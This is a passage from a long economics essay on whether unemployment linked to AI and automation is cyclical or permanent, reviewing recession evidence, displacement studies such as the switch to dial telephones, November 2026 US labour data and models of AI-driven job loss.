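Their evidence on mismatch is more convincing. According to NBER's *The U.S. Labor Market* (2013), a summary of their work, the mismatch between the industries unemployed people came from and the industries with vacancies rose in the recession and then fell just as quickly. The mismatch between occupations fell below its earlier level. Construction accounted for 19.4 percent of the rise in unemployment and 21.5 percent of the fall during the recovery, so builders were not stuck in a trade with no work for them. Retraining them as nurses or teachers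 would not have got them jobs straight away, because those fields also had more unemployed people than vacancies.

Rothstein looked for places and industries where employers were short of workers, and found very few. One was mining and logging, thanks partly to an oil boom in North Dakota, but it employed only 0.5 percent of American workers. By 2014 the information industry, where one might expect new technical skills to be scarce, had recovered only a third of the jobs it had lost. Unemployment was still higher than before the recession in 302 of 394 metropolitan areas.

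He considers wages the most decisive evidence, because employers who can't find staff have to outbid each other. In Equitable Growth's *The Great Recession and its aftermath*, a short version of the study, he reports that median pay fell about 3 percent after inflation between 2008 and 2014. Real pay began to rise only in early 2015, helped by cheaper energy.

The best evidence on the other side was the Beveridge curve. At any given unemployment rate, the share of jobs that were vacant was about 0.75 percentage points higher than before the crisis. Krueger, Cramer and Cho found no such shift when they counted only people out of work for six months or less, which suggested employers were ignoring the long-term unemployed. Rothstein thought employers might have become choosier. Job openings were at a record high in 2015, but workers were still quitting less often than in 2006, which would be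 unlikely if good jobs were easy to get.

Kocherlakota had changed his mind by September 2012, when he called for keeping interest rates near zero until unemployment fell below 5.5 percent. Unemployment was 5.3 percent when Rothstein was writing, and by 2019 it had fallen to 3.5 percent without a surge in inflation. This counts strongly against a permanent mismatch, but less strongly against one that resolves slowly, because ten years is long enough for people to retrain, move or retire.

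### Why the two causes mix

Firms may automate during a slump, so weak demand and automation can both explain job losses, though participants in both disputes treated them as rival explanations. A busy firm loses sales if it stops to reorganise, but a firm with few orders loses little by installing new software and may be laying people off anyway.

In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied routine jobs, those that follow set procedures, such as clerical and assembly work. They found that around nine-tenths of the fall in routine employment since the mid-1980s happened within a year of a recession. Routine jobs had come back after earlier recessions but largely did not after those of 1991, 2001 and 2009. Jaimovich and Siu calculate that total employment would have recovered much faster if routine jobs had rebounded as they used to.

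If this is right, vacancies and wages during a recession will suggest weak demand even when automation is about to make many of the job losses permanent. The permanent losses become apparent only when hiring resumes and some jobs do not return.

The timing alone doesn't show that machines replaced the workers. Many routine jobs are in construction and manufacturing, which shrink in any recession, and manufacturers also moved work abroad. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, examined 71 recessions in 17 countries. Industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots had not recovered jobs more slowly in recent decades, so technology does not seem to cause jobless recoveries outside the United States. For the same machines to have this effect in only one country would be odd, unless American firms find it easier to lay people off.

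Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, used online job advertisements to compare American cities. After the 2008 recession, employers raised their requirements more in harder-hit cities. The share of advertisements asking for a given level of education rose about 5 percentage points more in badly hit cities than in lightly hit ones, and the gap remained at the end of 2015. Firms that raised their requirements also tended to invest more, and requirements rose most in routine office work.

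Employers may have raised their requirements simply because a weak labour market let them. Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2016), in *Downskilling*, found that requirements fell again as local labour markets recovered between 2010 and 2014. For each percentage point that unemployment fell, the share of advertisements asking for a degree fell by about 0.27 percentage points. This accounts for part of the pattern, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap between cities lasted until 2015 or why firms' investment rose with it. Some firms probably used the slump to change how they worked. It is unclear how many jobs were lost as a result, because an advertisement shows what an employer wants, not how many people it hires.

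### Layoffs that reduce spending

Cause and effect could also run the other way, from automation to weak spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry whose workers spend part of their pay on what the industry sells. When a firm replaces workers with AI, it keeps all of the savings, but its competitors bear most of the lost sales. For each job a firm started with, automation changes its profit by

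s × α − ℓ × ᾱ − (k ÷ 2) × α²

Here α is the share of jobs the firm automates, ᾱ is the average share across all firms, s is the saving per automated job, ℓ is the sales that the industry loses per automated job, and k measures how quickly automation gets harder. The lost sales are

ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

where w is the wage, η is the share of lost pay that workers recover through new jobs or benefits, and λ is the share of their income that they spend in the industry. With N equal firms, each bears only ℓ ÷ N of the sales lost through its own layoffs. This gives

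share each firm automates = (s − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k

share that would be best for all the firms together = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

Suppose a firm saves $35,000 by replacing a $50,000 worker with AI that costs $15,000. If displaced workers recover 30 percent of their pay and spend half of their income in the industry, each layoff costs the industry $17,500 in sales (0.5 × 0.7 × $50,000). With ten firms, the one that made the layoff loses only $1,750 of that, so it gains $33,250 overall, while the ten firms together gain $17,500. Firms then automate 1.9 times as much as would maximise their combined profits ($33,250 ÷ $17,500).

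Spending in this industry is weak, but a general stimulus would not restore the jobs. A universal basic income would raise sales without changing s, ℓ or k, so firms would automate just as much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend taxing each automated job instead.

The result depends on the basic model's assumption that owners spend none of their extra profit in the industry. If they spent half of the savings there, total spending in this example would not fall, leaving aside the cost of installing the AI. Output is also fixed, so lost sales reduce prices and profits but don't cause a second round of layoffs. The model therefore doesn't show that automation would set off a general slump.

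Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's most testable prediction is that profits would fall during mass layoffs, whereas cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. They accept that displacement has not reached the scale this would require. For now, AI seems to be adding to total spending. According to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026), the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent from July to September, helped by a boom in AI investment.

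### What a central bank should do about it

Central banks have to decide which kind of unemployment they face before the evidence is clear. In February 2026, when unemployment was 4.3 percent, two Federal Reserve governors discussed how they might respond if AI raised it. Cook (2026) warned in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* that a rise in unemployment during a productivity boom may not mean more slack. Cutting interest rates might then raise inflation without bringing back many jobs, and education and training policy might do more good.

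Barr agreed that monetary policy can't cure structural unemployment, but stressed that policymakers might struggle to tell structural from cyclical changes as they happen. Structural change may also affect only some parts of the labour market. He expected AI to spread gradually, with painful but fairly short disruption, and thought the evidence so far was consistent with that.

Barr concluded that AI was unlikely to be a reason for cutting interest rates. He accepted that an economy that produces more per worker can grow faster without inflation, which is an argument for lower rates. But he expected a productivity boom to push rates up, because firms need to borrow for data centres and equipment, and households that expect higher pay may save less.

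If a central bank mistakes a slump for job loss to automation and keeps rates high, people stay out of work longer and more of them suffer lasting losses. The opposite mistake causes inflation. In the early 1960s and again after 2008, the people who urged more spending were largely right, but inflation was low both times, so policymakers could add spending and see what happened. Doing that is riskier when inflation is already high.

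### The United States in November 2026

The latest American figures don't look much like either of the imaginary economies.

| | Latest figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.0% | 4.5% a year earlier |
| Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over | 2.4% | 2.9% a year earlier |
| Number of jobs | Down 6,000 in the month | Average gain of 67,000 over the previous 12 months |
| Hourly pay | Up 3.0% over the year | Inflation near 4% |
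| Job openings (October) | 4.6% | Highest since May 2024 |
| Hires (October) | 3.4% of jobs | Unchanged from September |
| Layoffs (October) | 1.0% of jobs | Near a record low |

The figures for unemployment, jobs and pay come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and those for October from Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*. The inflation figure comes from an economist quoted by Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*.

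With an ageing population and lower immigration, the country now needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady, so a month without job growth does not necessarily suggest a recession, as it once would have. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, puts the number needed in the low or middle tens of thousands a month. He also shows that, on consistent population estimates, the labour force grew by 337,000 over the year, compared with more than a million the year before, correcting a common claim that it shrank by a million.

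The long-term unemployed made up 28 percent of all unemployed people in November, the highest share since December 2021. Berger shows that the share rose because short-term unemployment fell, so the rise doesn't necessarily indicate slack. Nearly all of the past year's decline in unemployment was among people who had been looking for work for 14 weeks or less. The same 1.9 million long-term unemployed would have been about 25 percent of last year's 7.8 million unemployed. Still, the number out of work for 15 weeks or more has hardly changed as the labour market has improved, so the recovery has done little for them.

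The low hiring rate is not strong evidence of slack either. Employers hired 3.4 percent of their workforce in October 2026, compared with about 3.9 percent a month in 2019, when unemployment was slightly lower. But most hiring replaces people who leave. In October 2026, 2.1 percent of workers quit and employers laid off 1.0 percent, so replacing them accounted for 3.1 of the 3.4 points. Hiring is low mainly because few people are leaving their jobs. Employment is not low, since 80.7 percent of people aged 25 to 54 are in work, slightly more than in 2019.

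Slow pay growth is the main evidence that demand for workers has weakened. When fewer people are available and employers want as many as before, pay should rise faster. Instead, pay grew over the past year at its slowest rate since May 2021, and prices rose faster than pay. Some of the gap between price and pay growth may come from energy prices, which the conflict with Iran has pushed up. Pay has also grown a little faster in the past three months, at an annual rate of 3.65 percent. But a smaller supply of workers can't by itself explain the slower pay growth over the year.

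Unemployment is slightly below the Congressional Budget Office's long-run estimate of the natural rate, so by the usual measure there is little slack. With output growing at 4.3 percent and inflation near 4, the economy isn't short of spending either. Employers' demand for workers still seems modest for such a strong economy. AI could be one reason, but so could high interest rates, or an investment boom that involves heavy spending on equipment but few workers.

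The distribution of unemployment gives little support to the idea that AI is already removing jobs nationwide. Graduates do much of the work that AI can assist with, and unemployment among those aged 25 and over has fallen. Hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI is weak, but the shortfall is too small to show up clearly in national totals.

The figures for finance conflict. Employment in financial activities has fallen by 129,000 since May 2025, which could be a sign of automation. But Irwin reports that openings rose in October by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. If firms fill these jobs over the winter, the earlier losses will look more like a pause in hiring. If the openings stay unfilled while pay in finance barely rises, the more likely explanation is that employers are being choosy.

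## What happened to workers displaced by technology

Losing a job to a machine may do more lasting harm than losing it in a slump, because other employers in the trade can buy the same machine. A laid-off builder can wait for construction to pick up, but a typist laid off in 1990 was much less likely to find typing work again. But employers often adopt machines slowly, and they may do so while other employers are hiring. Past cases suggest that many of the people who held the jobs did worse for years, while those who started work later mostly found other work.

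### Dial telephones, one city at a time

In 1920, most Americans making a telephone call first spoke to an operator, who connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. About 4 percent of the nearly 3 million young, white, American-born women with jobs were telephone operators. AT&T, which ran most of the network, then began installing mechanical switches that let callers dial numbers themselves. By 1940, 60 percent of its telephones had dials.

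*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies the effects of the change from manual to dial telephone service by comparing cities that changed at different times. Engineers completed the change in a few minutes by cutting the wires to the old switchboard, but similar places changed years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, got it in March 1939. Larger cities generally changed first, because connecting calls by hand became more expensive as the number of subscribers grew, so the comparisons account for population. Before the change, young women's employment had followed similar trends in the cities that were about to get dial service and in other cities.

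The main analysis covers 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people, of which 261 had dial service by 1940. In those 261 cities, the number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent almost at once. But AT&T did not finish converting its network until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that AT&T had built nearly every other part of its business around the operators and had to reorganise before it could replace them.

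### The operators who lost their jobs

Women usually changed their surnames when they married, which makes them hard to trace from one census to the next. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with family trees that amateur genealogists had put online. They linked about 27,500 operators to their census records ten years later, along with women from the same neighbourhoods who were of similar age and background but had other jobs. The effect of dial service is then

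effect = (operators − neighbours, in cities that changed) − (operators − neighbours, in cities that did not)

Subtracting the neighbours' results removes anything that affected all working women in a city, such as a local slump.

| Effect of dial service ten years later | All operators | Aged 26 or over at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone company operator | −8.7 points | −13.9 points |
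| Working at all | −4.2 points | −6.6 points |
| In a lower-paid occupation, if working | +10.5 points | +9.0 points |
| Typical pay in her occupation, if working | −5% | −4% |

A stricter version of the comparison gives similar results for the whole group but leaves the older women's pay uncertain.

These averages look small partly because most of the women would have left the switchboard anyway. Only 41 percent of the women in the sample, including the neighbours, had any job ten years later. For every 100 operators in a city that changed, about nine lost a job they would still have held a decade later, and about four fewer were working. So roughly half of those nine were in other work and the other half had no job. The pay figures may also understate the loss. The census didn't record wages until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross used the median pay of women in each occupation, which misses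 anyone who earned less than usual for her new job.

A 1933 government survey covered 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 were working elsewhere, but many had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

### The young women who came later

Young women who reached working age after the change did much better. About 40 percent of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 had jobs, and dial service changed that share by only 0.03 percentage points, although it removed operator jobs equal to 0.66 percent of the group. But the margin of error is about 0.8 points either way, so it's still just possible, from this result alone, that nothing replaced the lost jobs.

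The growth of other occupations is better evidence that other jobs replaced the lost operator jobs. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. Some increase was inevitable because the shares must add up to 100. But if the lost share had spread across all other occupations in proportion to their size, secretarial work would have gained only about 0.2 points and restaurant work less than 0.1. The replacement jobs were not always as good. Women in their early twenties often became secretaries, at similar pay to operators, but teenagers more often became waitresses, and the typical pay of teenagers' occupations fell by about 2 percent.

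Feigenbaum and Gross think the new jobs appeared because employers found new uses for workers they had previously competed with the telephone company to hire. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, as when a doctor hires a stenographer to take notes on patients. Cheaper telephone service doesn't explain the new jobs, because telephone charges usually went up after the change. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that young women's wages fell or that other groups lost jobs to them, but their data could not have ruled out a 10 percent fall in wages. Office work was also expanding across the country, which made it easier to find a different job.

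In the cities where the Depression was most severe, young women's employment did fall after the change. This suggests that later cohorts adjust well to automation only when other employers are hiring, and that during a slump the loss of one occupation can reduce total employment.

### Old skills and new requirements

Technology can also increase the earnings workers lose after a layoff it didn't cause. A draughtsman laid off in a slump may find that employers now want someone who can use design software. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) used nearly all American online job advertisements to measure how fast skill requirements were changing in each occupation. They estimate that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss. People who lack the new skills move to occupations that still use their old ones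 but pay less. The result comes mainly from workers who left the occupations most exposed to technological change. Braxton and Taska think retraining during unemployment might help.

This may explain some of the loss that Lachowska and colleagues attributed to worse matches between workers and employers. But employers also raise their requirements when the labour market is weak, so some of the 45 percent could be due to the weak market rather than technology.

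New technology can harm experienced workers even when it creates jobs in their occupation. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, linked patents to individual workers' earnings. After labour-saving technologies appeared, workers of all kinds earned less and were more likely to lose their jobs. Technologies that made workers more productive raised total employment in the occupation, but older and highly paid workers still tended to end up worse off. The researchers attribute this to skills that are useful only with a particular generation of technology, which can make newcomers who learn the latest technology more valuable than experienced workers.

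### Why losses look smaller in Sweden and the Netherlands

Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Individual consequences of occupational decline*, found much smaller losses among Swedish workers. They used American government handbooks to identify occupations that lost at least a quarter of their jobs between the mid-1980s and the mid-2010s, such as typists and machine fitters. They then followed about 877,000 Swedes who were aged 25 to 36 in 1985, using the equation

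y(i) = β × D(k) + γ × x(i) + δ × z(k) + ε(i)

Here y(i) is person i's total earnings from 1986 to 2013, and D(k) is 1 if the person's 1985 occupation, k, later declined and 0 if not. x(i) stands for personal characteristics such as age, education and earlier earnings, z(k) for features of the occupation such as its expected growth, and ε(i) for everything else. β is the loss from starting in a declining occupation.

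Edin and colleagues estimated that workers in shrinking occupations lost about 5 percent of their earnings over 28 years after adjusting only for personal characteristics, and about 2 percent when compared with people in similar occupations and industries. The lowest-paid third of workers in each occupation lost 8 to 11 percent. Annual losses were largest during the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s. Declines linked to technology did no more damage than other declines.

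In the Netherlands, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, studied people whose own employer had automated. An earlier version describes data on 35,567 firms from 2000 to 2016, including what each firm paid outside specialists for automation, such as self-service checkouts or warehouse systems. Bessen and colleagues looked for years in which

automation spending ÷ total costs ≥ 3 × the firm's average ratio in other years

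About 29 percent of the firms had at least one such year, and most of those had only one. Firms that automate grow differently from firms that don't, so the study compares firms that automated at different times. Over the five years after a firm automated, employees who had been there for at least three years lost a total of 9 percent of one year's earnings. They worked fewer days, but their daily pay did not fall. Benefits offset only part of the loss, and some older workers retired early. Spending on computers had no such effect.

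These losses look tiny beside those that Davis and von Wachter found after American mass layoffs, but the studies average over different people.

| People counted | Average loss of earnings | Period |
|---|---|---|
| American men laid off from steady jobs | 10–20% | 20 years |
| Swedes whose occupation later declined | 2–5% | 28 years |
| Dutch employees of firms that automated | About 2% | 5 years |

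Everyone in the first row lost a job, but most people in the other two rows may not have, so a small average loss in those rows could include severe losses for a few. For example, the Dutch study's average loss of 9 percent of a year's pay over five years would result if one employee in ten lost their jobs to automation and each lost 90 percent of a year's pay, while the others lost nothing.

Losses also depend on the pace of change. An occupation can shrink for years without layoffs if employers don't replace people who retire or leave. Many Swedes who started in declining occupations left them, and in 2013 they were 11 percentage points less likely than similar workers to be in the same occupation. In *Automatic Reaction*, an earlier version of the Dutch study, Bessen and colleagues also found that automation works more gradually than a mass layoff and displaces far fewer people. Swedish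 retraining programmes may also have limited the losses, although Edin and colleagues found similarly modest, if less certain, losses in the United States. They warn that losses could be larger if machine learning replaces occupations faster, or if it affects professionals who have invested heavily in specialised skills.

### Fewer moves into better jobs

Workers can lose future earnings to technology without losing their jobs. Suppose an assembler earns $40,000 and has a 20 percent chance of becoming a supervisor earning $60,000 within five years. Her expected pay in five years is $44,000. If robots halve the number of supervisors the factory needs, her chance falls to 10 percent and her expected pay to $42,000, though she still has the same job at the same wage.

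In *Robotization and occupational mobility*, Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026) measured how robots affected workers' "career value", the present value of a worker's expected future earnings, given the usual moves from her occupation into others. They combined more than 18 million American résumés with local wage data. To separate the effect of robots from that of other local conditions, they predicted robot use in each area from its mix of industries and from robot adoption in Europe.

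One extra robot per 1,000 workers lowered local career values by about 1.5 percent, or $3,360. About two-thirds of the loss came from lower wages and one-third from fewer moves into better-paid occupations. People with 6 to 20 years of experience lost the most, and a degree gave little protection. Like the comparisons of areas exposed to Chinese imports, these estimates don't give a national total.

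Across the country, fewer upward moves lowered career values by $12,500 between 2000 and 2016, cancelling most of the $16,100 gain from higher wages. Robots can't explain all of that decline, because weak hiring during the deep recession of 2007 to 2009 also kept people from moving up. But the decline points to a loss that studies of layoffs miss, because it also affects people who kept their jobs.

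### Four decades of layoffs in technology-hit occupations

Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs have compared people who lost jobs to technology with other people who lost jobs. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes their April 2026 note, in which they followed more than 20,000 Americans, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s. The economists counted people as displaced by technology if they had lost jobs in the occupations where technology reduced employment most in the decade of the job loss.

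These workers took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and their pay fell by over 3 percent more when they did. Over the next ten years, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never been displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. By this measure, losing a job in one of these occupations cost about twice as much as an ordinary job loss. Many moved into more routine work that required less analysis and less contact with others.

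A recession made the disadvantage worse, adding about three weeks to the extra time out of work and 5 percentage points each to the extra risk of becoming unemployed again and of leaving the labour force. Losses were about half as large for younger, college-educated and urban workers, who changed occupations more easily. People who retrained within three years also did better, although those who enrol may be more determined or have better prospects to begin with.

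The classification doesn't show why any particular person lost a job. A typist whose firm went bankrupt, for example, would count as displaced by technology. The doubling may therefore reflect the harm of being laid off from a shrinking occupation, whatever caused the layoff. Comparing displaced workers with people who never lost a job also attributes later bad luck to the first layoff, which is the problem Krolikowski identified. The gap between the two displaced groups is less affected by this problem.

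### The first layoffs from AI-exposed jobs

In October 2026 the bank published similar results for AI, which Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. The results come from the government's survey of displaced workers and cover more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. Those who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for people aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger people.

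The delay is about as long as in earlier waves of technological change, but it is too early to know whether lasting earnings losses will follow. The survey took place in January 2026, so it covers a full year only for people laid off at the very start of 2025. The April study needed ten years of earnings data to find its 10-point gap.

The results also don't show that AI caused the layoffs. An employer might cut an AI-exposed job because of high interest rates or because it hired too many people during the pandemic. Employers cited AI for 120,136 announced job cuts in the first nine months of 2026, about 21 percent of the total, but a firm may prefer to blame new technology rather than falling sales. Even if AI caused none of the layoffs, it could have made it take longer for workers to find a new job by reducing the number of similar jobs, much as Braxton and Taska found for earlier technologies.

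Younger people's faster return to work is consistent with the ADP payroll records, in which most of the shortfall comes from firms not hiring young people.

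## The argument that job loss to AI would be permanent

Nobody has yet followed people displaced by AI for long enough to see whether their losses last. The claim that the losses will be permanent therefore rests on predictions about what AI will be able to do and how employers and workers will respond.

People use the argument to support two conclusions. One is that workers who lose their jobs never regain what they lost, and the other is that the economy permanently employs fewer people. A translator who ends up working in a café at half her old pay has suffered a lasting loss, but total employment has not fallen. If firms keep all their staff but stop hiring beginners, and nobody else hires them, total employment falls without anyone losing a job.

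Most versions of the argument draw on four premises:

- Demand for human work does not return, so employers permanently want fewer people at wages that people will accept.
- Displaced workers can't move to the work that remains, or can do so only at much lower pay.
- Time out of work drives people out of the labour force.
- Their exit lowers total employment, and new cohorts do not make up the loss.

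Total employment stays lower for good if demand never returns, whatever the displaced workers do. If demand does return, employment stays lower only if the other three premises all hold. The displaced workers can be permanently worse off under much weaker conditions, because the jobs open to them need only pay less than the ones they lost.

### Whether new work replaces the old

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe two opposing effects of technology on the demand for workers. Automation reduces demand by giving machines tasks that people used to do. New tasks increase demand if people have a *comparative advantage* in them, meaning that people cost less relative to machines in the new tasks than in the old ones.

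New tasks have appeared on a large scale before. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite an estimate that about 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. The true share of new work is probably lower, because some of the titles added in the 1940s came from a reorganisation of the list. But new tasks don't always keep pace with automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower employment growth in the three decades before 2019 to faster automation, slower creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

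New work also tends to arrive late. An established firm can cut staff soon after AI starts answering its customers, but a start-up may need years to find customers and hire people. Esposito and Zhang built a model with this delay, in which a sudden jump in AI's efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent at once. The same gain spread over seven years cuts them by only about a quarter of a percent, and hours recover after about seven years. A fall in employment in the early years of AI would therefore be weak evidence that the lost demand for labour would never return.

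So far there is no clear job loss to interpret. Marginal Revolution's *More optimistic results on AI and job markets* (2026) quotes Jon Hartley, co-author of a new study, as saying that AI use is widespread but large-scale disruption of the labour market is not yet visible. Esposito and Zhang found that, up to early 2026, jobs appeared and disappeared at similar rates in industries with more and less exposure to language models. They point out that their model predicts this pattern, but that it would also appear if AI had no effect on payrolls. Other studies they cite found 10 to 20 percent more new businesses in industries where AI can do much of a founder's work, but those studies count applications and registrations, not jobs.

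The main objection to relying on new tasks is that AI may learn them too. A power loom could weave but couldn't keep accounts, so a weaver's children could become clerks. AI systems can now write and test large programs, prove new theorems and work for hours without supervision. If a new occupation takes ten years to grow and AI can learn it in two, that occupation will never employ many people.

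### If AI could do everything

Restrepo (2025) takes this objection to its limit in *We Won’t be Missed* by assuming that AI can do every kind of work, including physical and social work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Work that has to expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy, is *bottleneck* work, and other work, such as hospitality, is *supplementary*. In the long run, AI does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, though people may continue to do some supplementary work entirely themselves.

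If all work is bottleneck work and all workers have the same skills, output in the long run is

output = A × (Q + C × L)

Here Q is the amount of computing power, L is the number of workers, C is the computing power needed to replace one worker at the most demanding work she can do, and A is what one unit of computing power produces. An extra worker adds A × C to output, so her wage is A × C. If the computing power needed to replace a nurse could otherwise produce $50,000 worth of goods a year, the nurse earns $50,000 a year.

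The table shows what happens as computing power grows, for a workforce that 100 units of computing power could replace.

| Computing power (Q) | Workers, in units of computing power (C × L) | Labour's share of income | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% | A × C |
| 900 | 100 | 10% | A × C |
| 9,900 | 100 | 1% | A × C |

In Restrepo's model, almost all income eventually goes to the owners of computing power, but wages do not fall to zero. Restrepo argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AI. Suppose a representative 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced what they used to. If they earned more there than in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible if markets already employ everyone where they are most productive.

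Restrepo accepts that this argument fails if the zone also needs something scarce, such as land or energy, for which the AI economy can pay more. The argument also applies only to workers as a group. When AI takes over the last task that only one kind of worker could do, those workers' scarcity no longer raises their pay. Restrepo expects such changes to be gradual if computing power is the limit on automation. If software is the limit, pay can drop suddenly each time AI becomes able to do a new task.

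People still have jobs in this extreme case because the model assumes that everyone works at whatever wage the market offers. Employment would fall permanently if the market wage for many people dropped below the legal minimum or the least they would accept. It could also fall because people became rich enough to prefer more free time, but that would not be damage. So even if AI could do all work, the argument for permanent job loss would depend on wages falling very low for a large share of workers. Restrepo's model gives no reason to expect that unless land, energy or something else runs short.

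*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) uses a less extreme model and gets intermediate results. Labour's share of income settles at about 40 percent if no new tasks appear and at about 60 percent if new tasks balance automation. The outcome depends heavily on how many new tasks appear, which the simulation assumes and so can't predict.

If demand for human work did not return, most of the evidence on scarring would be irrelevant, because studies of layoffs and slumps measure the damage that remains after employers start hiring again.

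### Whether displaced workers could move to other jobs

If work remains, displaced workers still have to be able to get it. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) scores 356 occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing their jobs. The score gives equal weight to workers' savings, the similarity of their skills to those used in other occupations, the density of jobs where they live, and their age, with a larger share of workers aged 55 or over lowering the score.

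They found that the workers most exposed to AI are generally better placed than others. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, are in occupations that score in the bottom quarter. About 5 million of those are office clerks, secretaries and medical secretaries. Marketing managers and web designers are about as exposed to AI as secretaries but have some of the highest scores.

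This is good evidence about who would have the hardest time, but weaker evidence that the other workers would find new jobs. The scores are relative, so half the workforce would be above the median even if hardly anyone could change occupation. The advantage of exposed workers also comes mainly from their savings and from living in areas with many jobs. AI exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with savings but only 0.23 with transferable skills. Savings let people search for longer, though Manning and Aguirre acknowledge there is little evidence that this leads to better-paid jobs.

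The measure of transferable skills has another weakness, because it depends on official forecasts of which occupations will grow. It is calculated as

transferability = Σ (jobs × similarity × (1 + growth)) ÷ Σ (jobs × (1 + growth))

Each sum covers all the occupations a worker might move to. Suppose an analyst has only two options, each with a million jobs and no forecast growth. Her skills are a 0.9 match for the first and a 0.5 match for the second, so her score is 0.7. If AI eliminates the first occupation, its growth becomes −1 and her score falls to 0.5. Workers whose skills transfer best today may be relying on occupations that AI will also change. Manning and Aguirre warn that the scores could mislead if AI makes whole sets of skills redundant.

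Even workers who can change occupation may not recover their pay. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) estimates that workers in occupations harmed by AI recover about 25 percent of their relative wage loss by moving to other occupations, compared with 20 percent after earlier automation. The share is larger for AI because AI mainly affects cognitive work, and cognitive skills are easier to use in other occupations. These averages include workers who stay in their occupation, so those who move may recover much more.

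Exposure to AI does not necessarily lead to job loss. Papanikolaou (2025), in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, argues that the outcome depends on whether AI affects all of a job or only part of it. Automatic switches replaced telephone operators because they did nearly everything the operators did, whereas software that files an economist's expenses leaves the economist more time for economics. Papanikolaou cites a study he co-wrote, in which firms that adopted AI increased their total employment.

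But experienced workers can lose out even if demand for their occupation grows, as Kogan and colleagues found for earlier technologies. The premise that displaced workers can't move to equally good work is therefore fairly well supported for office clerks and older specialists. For most other exposed workers, the evidence is too indirect to tell whether it holds.

### How fast adoption could push people out

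People who can't find new work quickly may stop looking. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, argues that more people will do so if AI spreads faster, even if it eventually replaces the same number of workers. In his model, displaced workers have to retrain, but only a limited number can do so each year. When the queue is long, more of them give up and live on disability benefits or retire early.

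AI adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end. If a is the share of the eventual automation that has already happened, its yearly growth is

growth in a = κ × a × (1 − a)

where κ is the speed of adoption. Levy Yeyati assumes that AI eventually takes over 35 percent of work and that a tenth of this has already happened. The share of the workforce losing jobs each year is then

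displacement = 0.35 × κ × a × (1 − a)

Displacement peaks at 0.35 × κ ÷ 4, because a × (1 − a) reaches its maximum of one-quarter when a is one-half. The total still to come is 0.35 × 0.9, or 31.5 percent of the workforce, regardless of speed.

The speed also determines how long the transition takes. The ratio a ÷ (1 − a) grows at the constant rate κ. For adoption to go from 10 to 90 percent, this ratio has to rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9, which takes ln(81) ÷ κ years.

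| | Slower adoption (κ = 0.3) | Faster adoption (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Years from 10 to 90 percent adoption | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Total displaced, share of the workforce | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Peak displacement, share of the workforce per year | 2.6% | 8.75% |
| Lasting exit, share of the displaced | 8% | 26% |
| Lasting exit, share of the workforce | 2.5% | 8.2% |

Retraining works normally while few people need it. The number who finish and find work each year is

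completions = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 × U ÷ Z))

U is the number of people in the queue, and Z is the most people the system can handle in a year. The 1.26 comes from records of an American training programme and means that the average person would need about nine and a half months if there were no queue. In the main scenario, Z is 2.6 percent of the workforce, the same as peak displacement with slower adoption.

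| People in the queue, share of the workforce | Completions per year, share of the workforce | Average wait if the queue stayed that long |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.0 years |
| 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 years |
| 10% | 2.6% | 3.8 years |

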